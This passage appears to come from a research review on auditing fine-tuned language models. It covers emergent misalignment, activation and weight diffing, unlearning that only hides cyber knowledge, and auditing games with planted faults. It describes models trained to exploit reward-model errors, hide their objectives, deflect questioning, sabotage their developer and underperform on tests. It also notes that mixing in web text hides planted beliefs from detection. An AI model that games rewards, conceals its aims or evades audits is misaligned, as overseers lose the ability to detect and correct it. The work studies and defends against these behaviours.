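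They also searched a million web documents for the text that most activated these latents, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents made the models incoherent but not reliably misaligned. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, and models fine-tuned on those gave misaligned answers up to 10.8 per cent of the time. Random documents put through the same process had a weaker effect. So both the villainous content and its form matter. The text may have to look like an assistant's reply, or something about model-written text may contribute.

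Nadaf avoided the dictionary and took the directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. The differences in activation gave a small set of persona directions, which Nadaf then used in three tests:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
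|---|---|
| Remove the directions throughout bad-advice training | 0%, down from 27.7% |
| Add them to the original model | Up to 45.4% |
| Remove them only after training | About a third fewer |

Removing random directions during training left the rate at 27.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the persona directions existed before the harmful training and contributed to its effect. Removing them after training had only a modest effect, which suggests either that the trained model has other routes to misalignment or that this intervention is too weak. Removing them during training prevented misalignment completely, but it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Nadaf cannot tell whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to play any bad character.

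### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training with different random seeds, only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it.

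Vetter and colleagues, by contrast, produced misalignment in all four of their models, at rates of 17 to 35 per cent. They trained the models on bad advice and used a single random seed. Bad advice also had a stronger effect than insecure code in OpenAI's experiments. The security-course control is also less reliable in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when the code was framed as educational.

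That control matters because a rival explanation involves no persona. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute the effect to overlapping features. If a harmful feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction that training strengthens, each unit added along the trained direction also adds 0.3 units along the harmful one. Harmful behaviour would then spread because its features lie close to the trained ones, without the model inferring anything about who wrote the data.

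The original GPT-4o control supports the persona account, since nearly the same code had a much weaker effect when its purpose was innocent. But a different framing also activates different features, so the control does not rule out the geometric account. The two accounts may be compatible if pretraining places the features of a malicious character close together.

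## Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

The models trained on bad advice were made by narrow fine-tuning, in which all the examples concern one subject or task. Researchers make most model organisms (test models with planted faults or quirks) this way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that an auditor can often discover the subject of such training without a dictionary or a relevant prompt. It can be enough to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few words of ordinary web pages.

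### The activation difference lens

Minder and colleagues call their method the activation difference lens. It has four steps:

1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base activations from the fine-tuned ones and average the result over all the texts, separately for each position *j*:
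   δ_j = mean of (h_j^tuned − h_j^base)
3. Translate each average difference into words.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, and see what it writes.

Averaging removes differences that depend on the particular text and keeps the shift that occurs on every text. For example, if the differences on three texts are (0.9, 0.4), (1.1, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1), the average is (1.0, 0).

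For the third step, the researchers used the logit lens and a second method, Patchscope, which gave better results. Patchscope uses the model itself to translate the difference into words. Its prompt lists a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a question mark. The researchers insert the difference into the activation at the last token, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the inserted vector.

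In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model with the difference added began its reply with "Triple the risk to make returns?" Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. Its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across all the models, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words at the most informative of the five positions were relevant to the fine-tuning.

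### An agent that reads the difference

The researchers tested 33 model organisms built from seven models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters:

| Kind of organism | Number | What the fine-tuning taught |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | A false claim, through invented documents (for example, that cakes should bake at 450°F) |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports |
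| Taboo | 6 | To give hints about a secret word without saying it |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | A love of cats, through sequences of numbers |

Researchers who already know the subject of the fine-tuning can easily see it in a list of words, so Minder and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 identify it instead. The agent received the translated words and the steered answers but no hint about the subject. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents could only chat with the models. A separate model graded each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

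| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation difference lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation difference lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a grade of 2 is easy to get. For a false-fact model, the agent only had to name the general topic, such as cake baking. For an emergently misaligned model, it could name the topic or notice that the advice was bad, so an agent that answered "medicine" would pass even if it had found nothing wrong. Without extra prompts, the lens revealed misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The chat-only agents did well on the Taboo models, whose replies openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.

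The choice of agent mattered little. When the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found no clear difference from GPT-5.

### Overfitting to uniform data

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking regardless of the input. Nothing in the training data discourages this, because no document is about anything else.

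They tested the idea by undoing the shift. At every position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

h_new = P · h_base + (I − P) · h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Suppose δ points along the first of two dimensions, the base activation is (1, 3) and the fine-tuned activation is (4, 5). The new activation is (1, 5), without the shift along δ but with the other change from fine-tuning.

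The replacement worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested this way. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in a Qwen model and a Llama model, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. It slightly worsened them in a small Gemma model, but so did replacing other directions, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's activations more generally.

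The researchers then kept 40,000 false-fact documents in the training data and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the level of an untrained comparison, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. This decline was smaller in the other models. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the traces and the false beliefs.

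A developer who wanted to hide a planted belief could therefore make it much harder to detect by adding web text to the training data. Minder and colleagues recommend the same step to make model organisms more realistic, but warn that the organisms may still have other unnoticed artificial features.

### Why model organisms are easier than real training

Ordinary chat training covers coding, conversation, refusals and much else. No subject is present in every example, so a constant shift towards one subject doesn't help the model. When Minder and colleagues applied their lens to models before and after chat training, they found little or no trace. Models adapted to a broader specialist domain had weaker traces than narrowly fine-tuned models, and the lens could partly detect them.

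A short final round of training on one subject left a stronger trace in these average activations than all the chat training before it. The researchers showed this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the chat model it was fine-tuned from. The difference then included all of chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

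A method that works on narrow organisms may therefore fail on a commercial model, where an unwanted tendency arises alongside thousands of other changes. The objection also applies to research on emergent misalignment, because many studies use models from Turner and colleagues, the source of the six misaligned organisms. Some of what researchers find inside those models may reflect uniform training data rather than misalignment. The lens is still useful for one realistic task, checking a model that someone has fine-tuned for a narrow purpose without disclosing the data, provided that person didn't mix in ordinary text.

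### A crosscoder that has to explain the difference

An average difference is a single vector, so if fine-tuning changes two things, the average blends them. A dictionary could separate them, but ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow fine-tuning. According to Kassem and colleagues, latents shared by both models crowd out those specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found much the same.

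Their Delta-Crosscoder counters this with the extra error term mentioned in the section on hidden triggers. The full loss is

loss = reconstruction error + λ_s · sparsity + λ_Δ · ‖Δ − (W_tuned − W_base) · z‖²

Here Δ is again the difference between the two models' activations, *z* lists the activations of the non-shared latents, and each *W* matrix holds those latents' directions for one of the models.

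For example, suppose the two activations are a distance *d* apart and the dictionary reconstructs both as their midpoint. Each reconstruction is off by d/2, so the ordinary error is d²/4 + d²/4 = d²/2. The new term adds λ_Δ · d². If λ_Δ is 1, the total loss is three times as large as it was without the new term.

Kassem and colleagues also reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and set separate limits on how many latents in each group can be active, so a non-shared latent no longer has to displace a shared one. For the training text, they have each model answer half of 200,000 general prompts, and both models then process all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to show the effects of fine-tuning, so differences between the models appear more often in the text. By default, the text also includes the fine-tuning data where it is available. An outside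 auditor would not have this data, but the researchers report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results.

They tried the method on ten organisms of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues had used. Six were emergently misaligned, two stated false facts as true, one concealed the word "gold" and one expressed a love of cats. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if at least one latent both steered the planted behaviour and activated on relevant text.

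| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with some latents set aside as shared | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both figures) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

All the earlier designs failed on the three misaligned Llama models. The Delta-Crosscoder found two separate latents in them. One could raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers, and the other controlled refusals. Turning the refusal latent up made the models refuse even harmless requests, and turning it down made them comply with dangerous ones. Training on bad advice had evidently changed how the models refuse as well as what they recommend, and an average of the two changes would have been harder to interpret.

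Some of the latents also steered the base model. Turning up the baking latent made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. Kassem and colleagues interpret such effects in the misaligned models as a sign that the capability was already there. For an invented fact, the added direction seems more likely to have supplied the content.

The evidence about false alarms is limited. In most organisms only the top-ranked of the three latents had any effect, so an auditor will probably have to discard some candidates after steering with them. Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no latent that either copy used noticeably more. On a scale where 0.5 means equal use, all the non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506. But identical models have identical activations, so Δ is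 always zero and contains nothing that could cause a false alarm. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be a harder test.

To compare the method with the activation difference lens, Kassem and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 each latent's most activating texts and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its answers were graded about as highly as the best published ones for the lens on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both methods got full marks on Taboo, and the lens did better on the cat-loving model. The researchers consider it an advantage that their method needs no agent to question the model, but the lens identified the subject in 82 per cent of cases without any questioning. The lens also requires no dictionary, whereas the Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens. An auditor who only wants to know the subject of a narrow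 fine-tuning can find it with less computation by using the lens. Training a dictionary is worthwhile when the auditor has to distinguish several changes.

### Comparing models neuron by neuron

Comparing neurons can also separate several changes, and it requires no extra training. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Each neuron writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, which they treated as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. If fine-tuning raises a neuron's activation on some text from 0.5 to 2, the model adds four times as much of the same vector. They interpreted the vector with the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates it into words the model might be about to say.

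They studied model organisms of backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This agrees with what Prakash and colleagues found for attention heads in Llama-7B. Auditors could therefore describe a base model's neurons once and reuse the descriptions for its fine-tuned versions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model can also be reused but, unlike the neurons, can miss new features.

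Shone and Dunlap say that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. The figures come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study. The test used 68 fine-tuning adapters. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief, reward hacking or an assumption about the user's gender, and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor, with no information about the training. It examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each set of tools, which makes 174 audits per set:

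| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readouts | 75% |

One of the models talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readouts still identified it in all three attempts.

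Steering added 21 percentage points and the neurons another 14, so more than half of the improvement came from pushing the model further in the direction it had already moved. The percentages cover only the altered models and do not show how often the auditor would have flagged an unaltered one. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using descriptions of the training. Adapters that each teach one hidden behaviour probably carry the strong traces that Minder and colleagues describe, so the same auditor might do worse on a model with a more varied training history.

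### Reading the weights themselves

An activation depends on what the model is reading, but a weight does not. A comparison of weights could therefore expose a behaviour for which the auditor has no prompt. The difficulty is that the difference between two weight matrices is another matrix, with millions of entries that mean nothing individually. A standard way to simplify it is to write it as a sum:

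W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term describes one change to the layer. The more an input points along *v*, the more of *u* the layer now adds to its output, scaled by σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so an auditor can start with the first few. A low-rank adapter, like the rank-one adapters that produced emergent misalignment, has only a few terms.

An auditor can translate the output side of such a change into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues used this method to recover "hate" from a sleeper agent without running it on a triggered prompt. But a list of words is a crude description, and the auditor has to guess how the words fit together.

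Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train the model to write the description itself. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many fine-tuned copies of one model. Each copy has a different, known change, paired with a correct description in plain language. The researchers then train a single additional adapter, *A*, that makes any of the copies answer a question about how it has changed:

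choose A to minimise Σ_i loss(description_i, given the question and the weights W_base + ΔW_i + A)

Because the same *A* has to work for every copy, it has to make the model's reply depend on ΔW_i, the change in that particular copy, and cannot just store one answer. The researchers can then add *A* to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model and ask it the same question. They demonstrated this on two tasks: reporting hidden behaviours and summarising knowledge gained in fine-tuning.

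The method produces a sentence that an auditor can check, which is more useful than a list of directions. But a fluent description may be wrong, and the adapter has only learned from changes that researchers thought to create, which a real fault may not resemble. Each base model also needs its own adapter, along with fine-tuned copies to train it.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers sometimes use fine-tuning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems, while keeping its other abilities. They usually judge the success of this "unlearning" by the model's score on questions about the forbidden subject. Comparing the model before and after unlearning can show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped giving the answers.

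Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models whose makers had tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide it instead. According to 新智元, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent, the result of random guessing, on the standard test, WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. It also reports that when the researchers removed the letters A to D and compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

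A right answer can sometimes look more plausible than the wrong ones even to someone who does not know the subject, so this ranking alone is not proof that the knowledge survived. Interventions on the models are better evidence:

| What unlearning had done | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Suppressed the answer in the last layers (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) | The answer seemed to form in the middle layers. Some neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times in TAR |
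| Shifted activations on security questions in one common direction (K-FADE and CUT) | Removing that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from between 32 and 47 per cent to between 72 and 84 per cent |

In a few of the models, resetting several dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier activity made some suppressed answers rank first again. A change this small could hardly have put the knowledge back, so the rest of the network must have kept it.

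The methods that did best on the standard test seem to work like a backdoor triggered by security-related text. Such text disrupts the model's computation, so the model performs badly on anything connected with the subject. An auditor who looked only at the scores would rate these models the most successful at forgetting.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without examining the model's internals. According to 新智元, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported in 2024 that they had fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be deduced from those. Accuracy recovered to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but changed questions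 and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. Hidden knowledge may be safe enough behind a service that monitors its users, but it is much less safe in an open model, where anyone can fine-tune the weights or reset a few dozen neurons.

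## Audits in which the fault was planted

Most of the researchers discussed so far knew which fault their method should find. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a fault and keeps the fault secret from the teams that look for it. Olah's team at OpenAI played a simple version with image classifiers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a later game in which four teams of researchers investigated a language model.

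### A model that exploits its grader

Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict how people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of becoming more helpful. To build a chatbot that does this, Anthropic invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even a recipe for an omelette. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

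1. They trained it on model-written documents that present the 52 errors as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors in its answers.
3. They trained it never to admit why it behaves this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The finished model also exploited the other five errors, which its training had only described, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. Anthropic concluded that the model had one general objective, to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly, because that belief was all these behaviours had in common. If the model had exploited only the 47 errors, it might have learned 47 separate habits instead.

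### Four teams and one set of documents

The four teams had different levels of access to the model and its data, and one received no training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. It asked them what had caused this behaviour and what else the model did for the same reason.

The teams soon noticed odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate, which the model justified as adding depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. The teams also tried prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. When those words looked like a hidden scratchpad, the model sometimes wrote next that it should not mention reward models.

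The three teams with access to the training data identified the fault, and the team without it did not. The decisive step was finding the small set of documents about reward models' errors. After that, a team could read the full list of errors or prompt the model about them. Anthropic acknowledges that a real fault may not come from such a set of documents, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams.

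### What the autoencoder added

One researcher on the best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the latents that activated. One of these latents also activated on training documents about reward models' errors.

A text search could have found the decisive evidence without any access to the model's activations, although the method at first looked like a way to read knowledge that the model was hiding. When Anthropic used the same sentence to search the training data for passages with a similar meaning, it found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

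The autoencoder was more useful when the search began from a symptom. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, latents for reward models' errors were active alongside those for cooking. Anthropic turned these latents on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate, a link between the documents and the behaviour that a text search cannot establish.

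The autoencoder also offered an advantage that an outside auditor would lack. Anthropic had trained it on the documents about reward models, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so it probably had latents for the subject that the teams were looking for.

### A public copy, compared at three stages

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it. They trained it first on Anthropic's documents, then to exploit the errors, and finally to resist questioning. The last two stages used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

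Information about the errors is harder to elicit from the copy than from Anthropic's original model. Having the original write the user's next message revealed such information in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 per cent. Both methods almost always failed on the copy.

The researchers also tried a standard autoencoder that had not seen the documents. Among the 20 latents most active at the start of the model's replies, they found one that activated when the model exploited an error, for example by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But in the original Llama model, this latent activates mainly on technical text, including chemistry. An auditor given that description would have had little reason to think of reward models, and the researchers are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team.

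Because the copy comes with a checkpoint from each stage, an outsider can study when its concealment developed. Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, used 3,573 pairs of answers, one concealing the objective and one confessing it. The table gives each latent's average activation on the concealing answers minus its average on the confessing ones:

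| Latent | Hoffend's description | After the documents | After learning to exploit errors | After learning to resist questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | Deflects with appreciation | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | Deflects with stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | Absent in the base model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | Changes sign during training | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

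The two deflection latents distinguished the answers only after the last stage. Hoffend concludes that the model learned to deflect because of this stage, not because it had learned to exploit the errors. If so, a detector built on an early checkpoint could fail on the finished model, for example if it relied on latent 33404, whose signal fell by about two thirds between the first stage and the last.

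This analysis, by one independent researcher, covers one model and only four of the 43 latents that Hoffend had previously linked to concealment. Hoffend averaged the activations over each answer before applying the autoencoder, which may blur the latents, and did not test whether they affect behaviour. The pairs also seem to be those that Sheshadri and colleagues used for the last stage of training. All three checkpoints were given the same prepared answers, so the table shows how they represent those texts but not which of them would conceal anything in answers they generated.

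Hoffend also tested whether the model follows a stated preference more often when the prompt attributes it to reward models rather than other judges. Its answers were scored as following the preference 80.0 per cent of the time for reward models, 80.0 per cent for peer reviewers and 78.4 per cent for general readers. This is weak evidence, because there was no comparison with prompts that stated no preference and the automatic scoring was crude. For example, any answer with more than three line breaks counted as following a preference for bullet points.

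### Agents as auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes three AI agents that can repeat the exercise. An investigator agent uses chat, data analysis and interpretability tools to look for a hidden fault. An evaluation agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88 per cent of its tests measured what they were meant to. A red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

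The investigator had the hardest task. According to the website ForgeIQ, it found the hidden objective in only 13 per cent of its attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first theory. Pooling the findings of ten investigators raised the figure to 42 per cent.

Testing tools on a single faulty model cannot show which ones work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

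Sheshadri and colleagues created four versions of each behaviour. They taught it to models through either transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. At this stage, the models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9 per cent. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, either by fine-tuning it on evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also penalises examples of confessions.

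The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in all but one of the 13 set-ups it also had one additional tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and set-up. The table shows some of the results:

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
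|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's messages, or continuing plain text (three separate set-ups) | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, a red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded continuation of plain text | 58.0% |

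In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the answers to the agent. The scaffolding made a large difference because the agent used the simple versions poorly. In two thirds of the audits where the agent was able to make the target continue plain text, it never did. When it could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the target would probably have used anyway.

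### Did the white-box tools help?

AuditBench included five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Behaviour taught through | Concealment taught through | Average change in success with white-box tools |
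|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fine-tuning on evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Fine-tuning on evasive answers | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The averages include honesty steering, which hurt performance throughout. The other four tools averaged about 51 per cent on the first kind of model, 11 points above chat alone. The scaffolded tools still did better overall.

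In one case, models were trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 with either of two scaffolded tools that had no access to activations. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. But when the target wrote the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

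The white-box tools sometimes revealed more than the agent could use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. The autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. To measure how informative a tool was on its own, they had another model judge the tool's output. The judge knew the hidden behaviour, so it only had to recognise a clue, while the agent had to work out what the clue meant. Demonstrations in which researchers already know the answer have the same weakness.

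Noisy tools could also mislead the agent. Steering towards honesty often made a model confess to misalignment it did not have, and the agent then followed the false lead. A more capable agent might handle all of these problems better, so the results may underestimate how much white-box tools could help current models. None of the 13 set-ups let the agent compare the target's activations with those of the original Llama model, so AuditBench provides little evidence about model diffing.

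Every audit in AuditBench involves a faulty model and ends with ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test of Anthropic's own procedure that included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal anything, which made them much easier to catch than a model that hides its aims.

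### Training a model to report what it learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the target model describe its own fault. They extended Diff Interpretation Tuning, which uses a single adapter that can be added to many fine-tuned copies of a model to make each one report how it has changed. That earlier method did not generalise to unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and a much more varied set of nearly 600 fine-tuned copies, with backdoors, harmful roles and harmless quirks. They also added a second training stage, in which another model scored the adapter's reports for accuracy and they used DPO to train the adapter to favour the accurate ones.

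They tested the adapter on models unlike those in its training:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| AuditBench (56 models) | The agent succeeded in 59% of audits, against 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool |
| Copy of the auditing game's model | Reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, against 2 without the adapter |
| Nine models that answer harmful requests in cipher | Their willingness to comply was identified in 57.8% of runs |
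| Two models that deliberately underperform on tests | Claimed some such behaviour in 33.0% of answers, against 15.8% for similar models without it |

The AuditBench lead may not hold. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that 11.2 per cent of the training pairs for their KTO models wrongly rewarded the model for writing the user's message. They retrained those models and repeated their experiments. The AuditBench success rates given earlier come from the repeated experiments, but the 59 per cent probably comes from the old models. With the retrained models, the best scaffolded tool alone reaches 58.0 per cent.

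For the auditing game's model, the adapter reported many symptoms but never their cause, the model's aim of pleasing reward models. For the cipher models, it reported their willingness to comply but not the cipher. A list of symptoms would still help an auditor, who could check each one by talking to the model.

The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original Llama model, which had none of the planted behaviours, the adapter often described behaviours from its own training set. The table's false-positive rate of 15.8 per cent covers only one kind of fault. An auditor would therefore have to treat the reports as leads to check.

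The adapter also works better on changes made after its training than on what was already in the model. In a test with two behaviours, it reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers when fine-tuning had added them later, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when the base model had them throughout the adapter's training.

On a smaller model, even a rank-one adapter acting on a single layer achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the model already contains the information and needs only a small change to express it.

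### When the training method decides the result

Averaged over the tools, audits in AuditBench succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. The best tool has the target model continue plain text. Audits using it succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on one group of models trained on documents, which are also plain text, but it helped much less on models trained on conversations. A tool may therefore do well partly because it resembles the way the researchers planted the fault.

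In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk, producing 61 models. Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on conversations, documents or pairs of answers, with or without unrelated text. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats the last part of a model's normal training with the quirk worked into the original data, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident.

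A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to audit, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models in each family showed their quirks at similar rates. With few exceptions, these rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens), each using the difference between the trained model and the original.

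The results still varied widely between training methods, and the methods' ranking depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation was not just noise. Integrated models were usually among the hardest to read. Mixing in unrelated text, which Minder and colleagues had recommended to weaken the traces of narrow fine-tuning, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

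The researchers also produced 96 "students" by training a clean model on a quirky model's answers. Teacher and student always had different base models, to prevent subliminal learning. The students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers but were much harder to read:

| Model | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
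| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student model doesn't pick up that style because it learns from its teacher's ordinary answers. If this is right, many published successes with white-box tools depend on the style of the training data as well as on the fault. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways.

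Their models are very small and their quirks harmless, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a commercial model. Their result for model diffing is more encouraging, since the tools generally did better when they could use the original model for comparison. But the researchers warn that many frontier models have no natural reference, and an outside auditor may lack the earlier checkpoints that a developer will usually have.

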